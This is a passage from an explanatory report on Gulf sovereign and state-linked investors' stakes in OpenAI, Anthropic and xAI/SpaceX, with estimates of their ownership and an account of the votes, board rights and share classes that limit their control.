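# Gulf state investment in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the question of control

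## Who are the Gulf investors, and what are they buying into?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are American frontier labs, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok and now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX. All three have sold shares to investors from the monarchies of the Persian Gulf. Some of these investors are sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Others are state-linked investors, companies that a government or ruling family directs or largely finances but that are not formally sovereign funds.

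The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the widest exposure. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, while the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and the Saudi company Humain in xAI. Kingdom Holding, another Saudi company, and the Oman Investment Authority have also invested in xAI. Whether these investments can shift control of a private company in a democracy depends partly on who directs each investor.

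### MGX

Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the UAE's seven emirates, set up MGX in March 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reported that the idea dated from 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, and that the company aims to have more than $100 billion in assets. According to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, created a council on artificial intelligence in January 2024, and the council announced MGX seven weeks later. The founding partners were Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of the Abu Dhabi government, and G42, an AI and cloud-computing company.

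Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser, chairs MGX, G42 and the council. MGX's two founding partners supply much of the rest of its board. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, is vice chairman, and Peng Xiao, who runs G42, is a member, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX second board meeting*. The other members are the Abu Dhabi official Jassem Al Zaabi, the American lawyer Martin Edelman and MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi. The same people attended a May 2026 meeting at which the board reviewed MGX's role as co-lead of a $122 billion OpenAI round, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026).

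It is harder to tell how closely Sheikh Tahnoon is involved in choosing the investments. At the meeting that the Media Office described, the board "reviewed and approved" strategic initiatives. In September 2025 it "reviewed and endorsed" deals that MGX had already made, including one with OpenAI (Khan, *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals*). In October 2026 the directors discussed the Anthropic and SpaceX holdings and ways of using some existing investments to return cash to early investors (Al Bayan, *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»*, 2026). All of this comes from official communiqués, which are a poor guide to who proposes a deal or who could stop one. They do show that Sheikh Tahnoon, the country's security adviser, chairs the board that approves the strategy.

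Journalists disagree about whether MGX is private or state-owned. The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) describes it as a private investment firm, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* calls it state-owned. Both descriptions have some basis, since Mubadala is owned by the state, but G42's investors include the American private equity firm Silver Lake as well as Mubadala. "State-linked" is the safer term, based more on who MGX's leaders answer to than on who owns its shares.

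The distinction between owning and directing matters more because much of the money MGX now invests comes from others. MGX Fund I closed in mid-2026 with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above its target, from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. They include regional sovereign funds, pension funds and other large institutions. According to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026), the emirate had never before relied on outside investors in this way. Investors in a private fund usually commit their money for years and let the manager choose the companies. If Fund I follows that pattern, a European pension fund's contribution increases the sum MGX can offer a lab, but MGX still makes the decisions in Abu Dhabi. Outside investors also restrain MGX, because they want a return, and a manager that gave up profit to serve Emirati foreign policy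 would probably find it harder to raise a second fund.

### Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Oman

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is a sovereign wealth fund in the ordinary sense. In its *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment*, a statement of how it meets a voluntary code for such funds, the QIA describes itself as a governmental authority with its own legal personality and budget. It reports to the Supreme Council for Economic Affairs and Investments, which the Amir, Qatar's ruler, chairs. According to the QIA's website, the council approves the fund's investment policy and oversees its performance.

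The Amir also picks the board. In March 2026 he reconstituted it by decree, with Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed bin Saud Al-Thani as chairman, according to The Peninsula's *Amir reconstitutes Board of Directors of Qatar Investment Authority* (2026). The ministers of finance, energy and commerce all have seats, Doha News reported in *Qatar Amir issues decree to reshuffle Qatar Investment Authority board* (2026). The fund is also a holding company for businesses in Qatar. Sergie's *Qatar Investment Authority consolidates domestic portfolio* (2026) reported that it has moved them into a new division that will hold more than 40 firms. An AI company that deals with QIA therefore deals with people who run the Qatari economy.

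Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) has "financial and administrative independence" and reports to the Council of Economic and Development Affairs, according to PIF's *About Governance*. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs the fund and, according to its annual report for 2023 (PIF, 2024), the council. The fund therefore has no independence from him, whatever independence it has from other ministries. He chaired the fund's board when it approved a strategy for 2026 to 2030 that focuses on "maximizing financial returns" (PIF, 2026), though one of the strategy's three portfolios exists to develop industries inside the kingdom.

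Humain is a PIF-backed AI company that the Crown Prince launched in May 2025 and chairs. He also chairs PIF, so a Humain investment in xAI falls under the same chairman as a PIF investment would.

Kingdom Holding is formally a private company with the Saudi state as a minority owner, through the roughly 17 per cent stake that PIF bought in 2022. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a nephew of King Salman, founded the company and owns most of it, and its shares trade on the Saudi exchange. In 2017 the Saudi authorities held him for nearly three months in a Riyadh hotel, along with other businessmen and royals, in what they called an anti-corruption drive. Even a private Saudi shareholder can vote its shares as it likes only if the Crown Prince does not intervene.

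The Oman Investment Authority is the smallest of the group and has the lowest profile. Sultan Haitham created this sovereign wealth fund by decree in 2020 out of older state funds. Its president, Abdulsalam Al-Murshidi, also chairs the board of the Gulf Investment Corporation, a finance company that the Gulf states own jointly.

### The states behind the funds

All four countries are hereditary monarchies. They count as autocracies because voters cannot remove their rulers and no independent legislature or court can overrule them. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties worldwide, gives the UAE 18 out of 100. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* cites that score together with the US State Department's human rights report for 2024, which listed credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention, censorship and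 the repression of individuals in other countries. The US government treats the UAE as a partner, so the State Department had little reason to exaggerate.

Freedom House also rates Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman "Not Free". In recent editions, Saudi Arabia has scored about as low as China, while Qatar and Oman have scored somewhat higher than the UAE. Saudi Arabia has no elected national legislature. Omanis elect a consultative council with narrow powers. Qataris elected most of their legislative council once, in 2021, but a 2024 referendum gave the Amir back the power to appoint all its members.

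Washington sees these states differently from China, which it treats as its main military rival, because they have a role in American defence. Qatar hosts Al Udeid, a major American air base, and the United States named it a major non-NATO ally in 2022. The UAE became a "major defense partner" in 2024. Saudi Arabia is among the largest buyers of American weapons. Oman lets US forces use its ports and airfields, and its relations with Iran are good enough that it can carry messages between the two governments. These defence ties have already affected AI policy. Washington relaxed its curbs on AI chips for the UAE after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

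A military partner can still use AI in ways that a democracy would not accept. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the UAE resembles China in its use of AI for authoritarian surveillance. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the Emirati government was spying on people through a messaging app called ToTok. In 2020 Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tied the app to G42 and to Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman of MGX. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept. The worry about Gulf capital is therefore more that a friendly government with its own views on dissent and surveillance might gain a say in a lab's work or how it is used, and less that the work might reach an enemy's army, as with Chinese capital.

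### What the money buys

A young company usually raises money in funding rounds. It creates new shares and sells them to chosen investors at an agreed price, and one or more lead investors normally negotiate the terms. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by its total number of shares. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a $380 billion valuation, with MGX as a co-lead, and $65 billion in May at a $965 billion valuation.

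If the second valuation includes the new money, as headline figures usually do, the investors in the May round together bought about 6.7 per cent of the company (65 divided by 965). So even a very large investment at this stage buys a minority stake, meaning less than half of the shares. The Intercept, otherwise hostile to the deal, also concluded that MGX's share of Anthropic was probably small and its influence limited. But a minority holder can still be powerful if it has special votes or a contractual veto, or if it is the largest of thousands of scattered owners.

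The labs need sums like these to pay for computing power. Training a frontier model and running it for customers takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and a lab has to secure the capacity before it knows how much revenue will follow. It can go bankrupt if it secures too much, but with too little it has to turn customers away. By June 2026, Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing power, or $15 billion a year, Semafor reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division have all lost more money than they have made, according to Arab News' *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026).

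Few investors can write cheques on that scale. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX joined the two Anthropic rounds, OpenAI's $122 billion round and a $20 billion round at xAI. Those four rounds total $237 billion. All of MGX Fund I, which has invested in 14 companies, would cover about a fifth of that. Losing Gulf money would therefore matter to a lab, but a lab could not fund itself with Gulf money alone.

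A stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), lets anyone buy a company's shares. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising $81.3 billion, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). After two days of trading, the company was worth $1.6 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). A listing gives existing shareholders a daily price and, in time, a way to sell. MGX, which bought more shares in the offering, put its unrealised gain, the profit it would have if it sold, at about $20 billion on the first day's closing price. The company must also publicly file a registration statement, the S-1, that sets out its finances, its main owners and their votes.

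Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies that must by law balance their shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This gives directors legal cover to refuse a shareholder who cares only about profit, but it does not restrict who can invest. Members of the public cannot sue a company for neglecting the balance. Under Delaware law, only shareholders above a modest ownership threshold can, which would include a Gulf fund with a large enough stake.

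### Control, influence and access

Legal control is the power to decide important company matters, such as who sits on the board, whether to sell the business or what the company may build. It comes from votes, the right to appoint directors or a contract, and anyone with the documents can check who holds it. The size of an investment is a poor guide to control, because a company can sell shares that carry few votes or none.

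Influence is the ability to change a company's decisions without the power to make them. Anthropic at first ruled out money from the Gulf on moral and national security grounds, then changed course. In a 2025 memo that *Wired* obtained and The Intercept quotes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the investment would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over the company. He still favored taking the money because he thought the benefit of having the capital was very large. His concession is somewhat more credible because he was arguing for the deal, but it is a forecast, and he named no decision that an investor had changed.

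Access to a lab's technology can mean anything from a chatbot subscription to a copy of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which would let the holder run the model without the lab. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had both set up their systems so that staff could use Claude, which any business customer can do without owning a share. More serious access would mean having the weights, unreleased models or the methods behind them, and the records are not evidence that either company has any of these.

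## How much of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do Gulf states own?

Probably no Gulf state owns more than a few per cent of any of the three labs. Outsiders cannot know the exact stakes, because a private company that raises money usually announces the total, the valuation and its main investors, but not how much each invested. The clearest exceptions are an Abu Dhabi company's purchase of about $500 million of Anthropic shares in 2024 and Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI. Most of the other stakes can only be estimated, though Anthropic's listing has made estimating much easier.

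### Anthropic

Gulf investors first acquired Anthropic shares through the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX had bought a large block of the shares in 2021, and after it collapsed in 2022, its administrators sold them to repay customers. The largest buyer in March 2024 was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which belongs to Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund that co-founded MGX. ATIC agreed to pay about $500 million, at roughly $30 a share. The money went to FTX's estate, not to Anthropic. Anthropic had limited say in who bought the shares, but it did rule out Saudi buyers.

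Hussain Sajwani, the founder of the Dubai property group DAMAC, bought from the same estate. DAMAC paid $50 million for about 1.67 million shares, at an $18 billion valuation, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. Sajwani is a private businessman, so this is not a state holding. At that valuation, he got nearly 0.3 per cent of Anthropic and Mubadala got about 2.8 per cent. Mubadala's stake may still be the largest percentage of the company that any Gulf state has held.

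Anthropic itself took money from a Gulf sovereign fund in September 2025, when QIA joined a $13 billion round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described this as opening a source of capital the company had previously ignored. QIA invested again in February and May 2026, though QIA (2026) gave no amount. MGX co-led the February round, joined the May round and bought more shares in the listing.

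| Date | Gulf investor | Transaction | Role | Amount paid | Anthropic's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | ATIC Third (Mubadala) | FTX share sale | Buyer | About $500 million | $18 billion |
| 2024 | DAMAC (private) | FTX share sale | Buyer | $50 million | $18 billion |
| September 2025 | QIA | $13 billion round | Participant | Undisclosed | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | MGX | $30 billion round | Co-lead | Undisclosed | $380 billion |
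| February 2026 | QIA | $30 billion round | Participant | Undisclosed | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | MGX and QIA | $65 billion round | Participants | Undisclosed | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | MGX | Stock market listing | Buyer | Undisclosed | About $1.49 trillion |

Anthropic (2025) called QIA a "significant" investor, but in a long list with pension funds and asset managers, so the word is a poor guide to how much QIA invested. Coatue, an American investment firm, put $250 million into the same round, according to Hedgeweek's *Coatue poised for multibillion-dollar gain from $10.5bn Anthropic stake* (2026). That bought about 0.14 per cent of the company. Coatue went on to invest $4.75 billion in all, for a stake worth 0.75 per cent of Anthropic at the $1.4 trillion valuation then expected for the listing. If QIA's three investments were about as large as Coatue's, it also owns somewhat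 less than 1 per cent, but it may have invested much more or much less.

Anthropic has not named any other Gulf fund that became an investor through the listing. Anthropic (2026) reported that the public offering raised $93.5 billion, including the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy. The company also sold $26 billion of stock privately to seven American and Taiwanese chip and technology companies.

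### Estimating MGX's stake in Anthropic

The best evidence of the size of MGX's stake is the unrealised gain of about $20 billion that an MGX spokesperson reported at the first day's closing price of $97.17. That gain equals the full value of about 206 million shares at that price. MGX owns more than that, because it paid something for its shares.

Calculating MGX's percentage stake requires the total number of Anthropic shares, and published figures imply different totals. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that Anthropic had put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. That implies about 16.9 billion shares in total, worth $1.65 trillion at the first day's close. At that total, MGX owns at least 1.2 per cent.

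The 5 per cent figure is rounded, however. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that the listing price valued the company at about $1.49 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which implies 18 billion shares. A fully diluted count includes shares the company has not yet issued but may have to, for example to employees or to lenders whose loans convert into stock. On that count, MGX's minimum stake is 1.1 per cent.

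Counting only existing shares gives a higher figure. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares come to 14.6 per cent of Anthropic, which implies that about 13.3 billion shares exist. On that basis, MGX owns at least 1.5 per cent. The choice of share count also explains why *Anthropic lists with a bang, then market blinks* (Mawson, 2026) gave a market value of $1.27 trillion while other reports gave $1.6 trillion or more. The percentages below use the 13.3 billion existing shares, because only those are owned today.

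How far MGX is above the minimum depends on what it paid per share, and the price rose steeply from one round to the next. The share marketplace Forge lists the May 2026 price as $589.01, which implies 1.64 billion shares at the time. Anthropic must have split its stock before listing, apparently ten for one, because ten times 1.64 billion, plus the 1.4 billion new shares sold in November, is 17.8 billion, very close to the fully diluted count. Adjusted for the split, the May price was about $59, the February price roughly $25 and the FTX price $3.

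These prices make it possible to test different histories against the $20 billion gain:

| If MGX acquired its shares this way | Total cost | Shares | Share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| At no cost (the minimum) | $0 | 206 million | 1.5% |
| Mubadala's FTX shares, plus purchases in February 2026 | About $2 billion | 226 million | 1.7% |
| All in February 2026 | About $7 billion | 277 million | 2.1% |
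| Equal sums in February and May 2026 | About $11 billion | 322 million | 2.4% |

The row with Mubadala's FTX shares rests on a guess about who now holds them, but the guess fits the evidence well. Varghese reported that MGX already had a stake in Anthropic before it co-led the February round, and that its spokesperson said buying over several rounds had kept its average entry valuation attractive. Mubadala's $500 million purchase would have become about 167 million shares, with a gain of almost $16 billion. Without cheap early shares like these, MGX would have needed to spend about $7 billion in February alone to be $20 billion ahead, while Coatue, one of the round's two leads, spent $2.5 billion.

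If Mubadala instead kept the FTX shares for itself, Abu Dhabi has two separate holdings in Anthropic. Mubadala's would be about 1.25 per cent, and the emirate's total could be more than 3 per cent. Mubadala may also have sold some or all of the shares since 2024.

MGX's stake also has a rough upper limit. Under US securities rules, a prospectus must name anyone known to own more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares. Amazon and Google together hold 3.7 billion non-voting shares, so there are at most 9.6 billion voting shares. Five per cent of that is 480 million shares, worth about $47 billion at the first day's close. To own that many with a gain of only $20 billion, MGX would have had to spend $27 billion, more than half of MGX Fund I. It has almost certainly spent less. A stake of between 1.5 and 3 per cent of all shares fits everything known so far.

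The spokesperson's figure is MGX's own, and investors' accounts of their own success deserve some caution. Sajwani told CNBC that his Anthropic stake was worth $3 billion, while Forbes put it at $1.9 billion, or about 0.1 per cent of the company. Allowing for the stock split, his FTX shares were worth about $1.5 billion at the close on 20 November. Forbes attributes most of his holding to those shares, so its lower figure looks more accurate.

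Better data should be available by mid-February 2027. Large investment managers that fall under US reporting rules must publish their holdings of listed American shares within 45 days of the end of each quarter, and the first reports to include Anthropic will show holdings at the end of December 2026. QIA and Mubadala have both filed these reports before. If MGX does the same, its exact number of shares will replace the estimate.

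### OpenAI

MGX is the only one of the Gulf state funds and state-linked companies with a well-documented direct stake in OpenAI, and it has bought shares there more often than at any other lab. Varghese described its part in the $122 billion round of March 2026 as its fifth follow-on investment, which means at least six purchases. Press coverage makes it possible to date three of them:

| Date | Gulf investor | Transaction | Role | Amount paid | OpenAI's valuation |
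|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | MGX | $6.6 billion round | Participant | Undisclosed | $157 billion |
| October 2025 | MGX | $6.6 billion sale of shares by staff | Buyer | Undisclosed | $500 billion |
| March 2026 | MGX | $122 billion round | Co-lead | Undisclosed | $852 billion |

MGX bought at most 1.4 per cent of OpenAI in the round it co-led, which was the largest private funding round in history. Amazon committed $50 billion to the round, and Nvidia and the Japanese company SoftBank committed $30 billion each. That left $12 billion for MGX and everyone else, including several other co-leads. The 1.4 per cent figure assumes that MGX supplied all $12 billion.

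MGX's older purchases are harder to put an upper limit on in this way. Investors bought about 4.2 per cent of the company in the entire October 2024 round and 1.3 per cent in the 2025 staff sale, and MGX was one of several buyers each time. Its total stake is therefore likely to be a low single-digit percentage, but public information doesn't allow as close an estimate as for Anthropic.

OpenAI has since raised money at a reported valuation of $1.25 trillion. Hedgeweek names Coatue, but not MGX, as a participant. If MGX stayed out, its percentage stake has fallen slightly. OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), so no public prospectus will list its main shareholders before then.

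### xAI and SpaceX

xAI has had the widest range of Gulf investors. QIA, the Oman Investment Authority and Kingdom Holding all bought shares in December 2024, according to Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*. xAI's announcement of that round also listed MGX. Kingdom Holding had already invested in May 2024.

| Date | Gulf investor | Transaction | Role | Amount paid | Valuation |
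|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Kingdom Holding | $6 billion round | Participant | Not in xAI's announcement | $24 billion |
| December 2024 | QIA, Oman Investment Authority, Kingdom Holding, MGX | $6 billion round | Participants | Not in xAI's announcement | About $50 billion |
| January 2026 | QIA, MGX | $20 billion round | Participants | Undisclosed | About $230 billion |
| February 2026 | Humain | Same $20 billion round | Participant | $3 billion | About $230 billion |
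| February 2026 | All of the above | Merger with SpaceX | xAI shares become SpaceX shares | None | xAI $250 billion, SpaceX $1 trillion |

Kingdom Holding and QIA also acquired some xAI shares without making a new investment decision. Both had backed Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022, and when xAI absorbed the renamed company, X, in March 2025, their holdings became xAI shares.

Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI is the largest published investment by a Gulf investor in any of the three labs. Humain said that it had become a "significant" minority shareholder. At xAI's valuation of about $230 billion, $3 billion bought roughly 1.3 per cent of the company. When xAI later merged with SpaceX, each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so xAI's owners received a fifth of the combined company, and Humain's stake became about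 0.26 per cent of SpaceX.

SpaceX then listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and sold $86.2 billion of shares, nearly 5 per cent of the company. If these were all new shares and Humain neither bought nor sold any, it now owns about 0.25 per cent of SpaceX. Humain did well financially, since that stake was worth around $4.4 billion at the listing price. But its percentage stake is about a fifth of the one it had in xAI, and it is now in a company with rocket and satellite businesses as well as an AI lab.

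The same reduction applies to every former xAI shareholder. If Gulf investors had supplied the whole $20 billion round, which they did not, they would have owned 8.7 per cent of xAI before the merger and 1.7 per cent of SpaceX after it.

Two Abu Dhabi conglomerates, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi Holding, had already invested in SpaceX in 2022, Hancock reported. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and International Holding Company, so his companies' combined stake in SpaceX is larger than whatever stake MGX obtained through xAI. The amounts are undisclosed, so nobody can calculate a total from the public figures.

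### Compared with the largest shareholders

Technology companies own far more of the labs than Gulf governments do. According to Anthropic's final prospectus, Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that these figures leave out the underwriters' extra shares, so both stakes are now very slightly lower. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $33 billion. Amazon also holds notes, a form of loan, that can convert into stock under certain conditions. If all of them converted, Amazon would hold 23.6 per cent.

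Anthropic limits how large these stakes can become. A contract caps Google's stake at 15 per cent, Fortune (2026) reported, and Amazon's notes cannot convert while its stake is above 12 per cent unless Amazon waives that condition. All of Amazon's and Google's stock is non-voting, a class that Anthropic issues mainly to strategic business partners, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The stock Anthropic sold in its public offering, including whatever MGX bought, was ordinary voting stock. MGX therefore has some ordinary votes, while Amazon, which owns perhaps seven times as much of the company, has none.

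Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owned about 26 per cent. Both have less now because the company has since issued many new shares. SoftBank expected to reach about 13 per cent with its $30 billion contribution to the 2026 round. There is no good reason to count SoftBank's holding as a Gulf stake. PIF and Mubadala were large investors in its first Vision Fund, which launched in 2017, but SoftBank invested in OpenAI through later vehicles.

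However, the gain made by MGX, a fund that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, would make it one of Anthropic's largest institutional shareholders, excluding founders and strategic partners, the Chinese news outlet 界面 reported. The American venture capital firms Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners each held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock at the listing price, or about 2.3 per cent, Dina wrote. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has about 240 million shares, or 1.8 per cent, which is probably close to MGX's stake.

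### One investor in three rival labs

MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which compete for the same customers, researchers and chips. In 2026 it joined xAI's funding round in January and co-led Anthropic's in February and OpenAI's in March. Because it owns part of all three, MGX does not need to guess which one will win, and if one falls behind, it loses less than if it had put all its money into that company.

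Investing in competing labs is also common among their other backers. Coatue, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon have each invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Sajwani says that he owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. In the early years of venture capital, many investors avoided backing direct competitors because a founder would not want to show confidential plans to someone who also advised a rival. The labs now need so much money that they can hardly insist that their investors stay out of rival companies.

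The arrangement may give MGX more information than power. Lead investors in a private round usually see detailed accounts and forecasts before they commit, and MGX has co-led rounds at two of the three labs. At their October 2026 meeting, MGX's directors noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both preparing for possible listings. The directors may have relied on published figures or ordinary investor reports. Still, MGX's board, which includes the UAE's national security adviser, has probably seen more of two competing labs' finances than either lab has seen of the other's.

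## What votes, board seats and vetoes come with the shares?

A Gulf fund could not use its shares to choose a director at OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX unless the people who already control the company agreed. The companies do not sell the decisive votes, which belong to a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI, the founders and an independent trust at Anthropic, and Elon Musk at SpaceX. But investors in private companies can also negotiate rights by contract, which can give a small shareholder more say than its shares do.

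### What a minority investor can ask for

Investors in a private company usually buy preferred stock, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares if the company closes or sells itself cheaply. Some of their rights are in the company's charter and belong to everyone who holds that class of stock. Others are in contracts, including side letters, which are private agreements between the company and one investor. A large investor in a funding round typically asks for several of these:

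| Right | What the investor gets | What usually happens at a listing |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Picks a director, who votes on budgets, executives and major deals | Ends, unless the company signs a new nomination agreement |
| Observer seat | Sends someone to board meetings who can speak but not vote | Ends |
| Veto over listed decisions | The company needs the preferred holders' consent to, for example, sell the business | Ends when preferred stock converts into ordinary stock |
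| Information rights | Regular accounts, budgets and sometimes inspections | Ends, and public reports take over |
| Right to join later rounds | Can buy enough new shares to keep its percentage | Ends |
| Registration rights | Can make the company register its shares for public sale | Continues, often for several years |

A board seat is the strongest of these rights, because directors hire and fire the chief executive and see confidential plans. But under Delaware law, a director owes loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, regardless of which investor picked them. One seat among seven or eight also rarely decides anything.

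A board observer sees much of what a director sees but cannot vote. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, took an observer seat in November 2023, after committing about $13 billion, and gave it up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining the partnership.

A veto usually belongs to a whole class of stock, so its value to one investor depends on how much of the class is needed to block a decision. Suppose a charter requires the consent of holders of 60 per cent of the preferred stock before the company can sell itself. Blocking a sale then takes just over 40 per cent, so a fund with 5 per cent would need allies with just over 35 per cent. The fund could block a decision alone only if it had negotiated a veto in its own name.

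Information rights normally cover a company's finances, not its model weights or research. They lose most of their value once the company goes public, because US securities rules then bar it from giving important unpublished information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential. A fund that agrees generally cannot trade on what it learns.

### What is public about the Gulf funds' terms

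Forge lists MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority among several dozen investors in a round of Anthropic preferred stock at $259.14 a share, the February 2026 price. The list also includes BlackRock, Fidelity and Singapore's Temasek. If they all bought the same series, MGX got the same charter rights as the others, even though it co-led the round, and any extra rights would have been in a side letter.

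A company that goes public in the United States has to file its material contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) covers the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed. They include an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement and financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google and the chip company Broadcom, but the article lists no separate agreement with a Gulf fund. This is fairly good evidence that no Gulf investor has its own board seat or veto at the listed company, because Anthropic could hardly have treated such a right as immaterial. It is weaker evidence about smaller privileges, such as extra financial reports while the company was private.

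The oldest Gulf holding may have come with no votes. CNBC reported in March 2024 that the Anthropic shares sold in the FTX bankruptcy, where Mubadala was the largest buyer, were non-voting. It is unclear which class they became when Anthropic reorganised its stock for the listing.

The terms of MGX's investments in OpenAI are not public. MGX has co-led a round there, which gave it a chance to negotiate, but neither company has announced a board or observer seat. One OpenAI director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, has a business tie to MGX. He joined the board in January 2025 and runs Global Infrastructure Partners, which set up an AI data centre partnership with MGX, BlackRock and Microsoft in 2024. He does not represent MGX and owes his duties to OpenAI.

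More is public about SpaceX, which absorbed xAI. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), some existing investors, including Google and the investment firms Valor and DFJ Growth, have a 2020 investors' rights agreement. The rights the filing describes are registration rights, which help investors sell their shares. No SpaceX director comes from a Gulf fund, and the filing's table of shareholders above the 5 per cent reporting threshold lists no Gulf investor.

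### Anthropic: five classes of stock

Anthropic has split money and votes among five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
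| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

General votes here are votes on matters put to stockholders as a whole, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. Class F is a single share, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that Class A holders will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any stockholder vote.

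The founders needed something like Class F because they own so little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2 per cent, one of the smallest in recent decades for a founder still running a company when it goes public.

MGX's voting power depends on how many Class A shares exist. Of Anthropic's roughly 13.3 billion shares, Amazon and Google hold about 3.7 billion in Class N and the company's Public Benefit Fund holds another 0.85 billion, which leaves at most about 8.7 billion Class A shares. If MGX owns 1.5 to 3 per cent of the company, or about 200 to 400 million shares, all of them Class A, it has 2.4 to 4.6 per cent of the Class A votes. Class F halves that, to between 1.2 and 2.3 per cent of general votes.

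The founders start with 50.1 per cent of the votes. Their Class A shares, about 1.7 billion of them, bring that to nearly 60 per cent if they vote together. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity, so this extra margin should shrink, but perhaps more slowly than the pledges imply. According to Rijo, two charities that hold Anthropic shares have irrevocably given Amodei the right to vote those shares. A founder can also give away 98 per cent of their shares and still have a say in how the founders vote Class F.

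#### When Class F stops protecting the founders

Class F has two weak points. Unless a majority of the founders agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public shareholders in effect decide. Class F also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it.

The seven founders can deadlock on a yes-or-no vote only if someone abstains or a departure leaves an even number, because otherwise one side has a majority. They can also deadlock when choosing among three or more options. The lapse is harder to reach than a deadlock, because at least five founders would have to leave.

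| Situation | MGX's weight in a general vote | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of founders agree | 1.2–2.3% | The founders |
| The founders deadlock | 2.4–4.6% | A majority of Class A votes |
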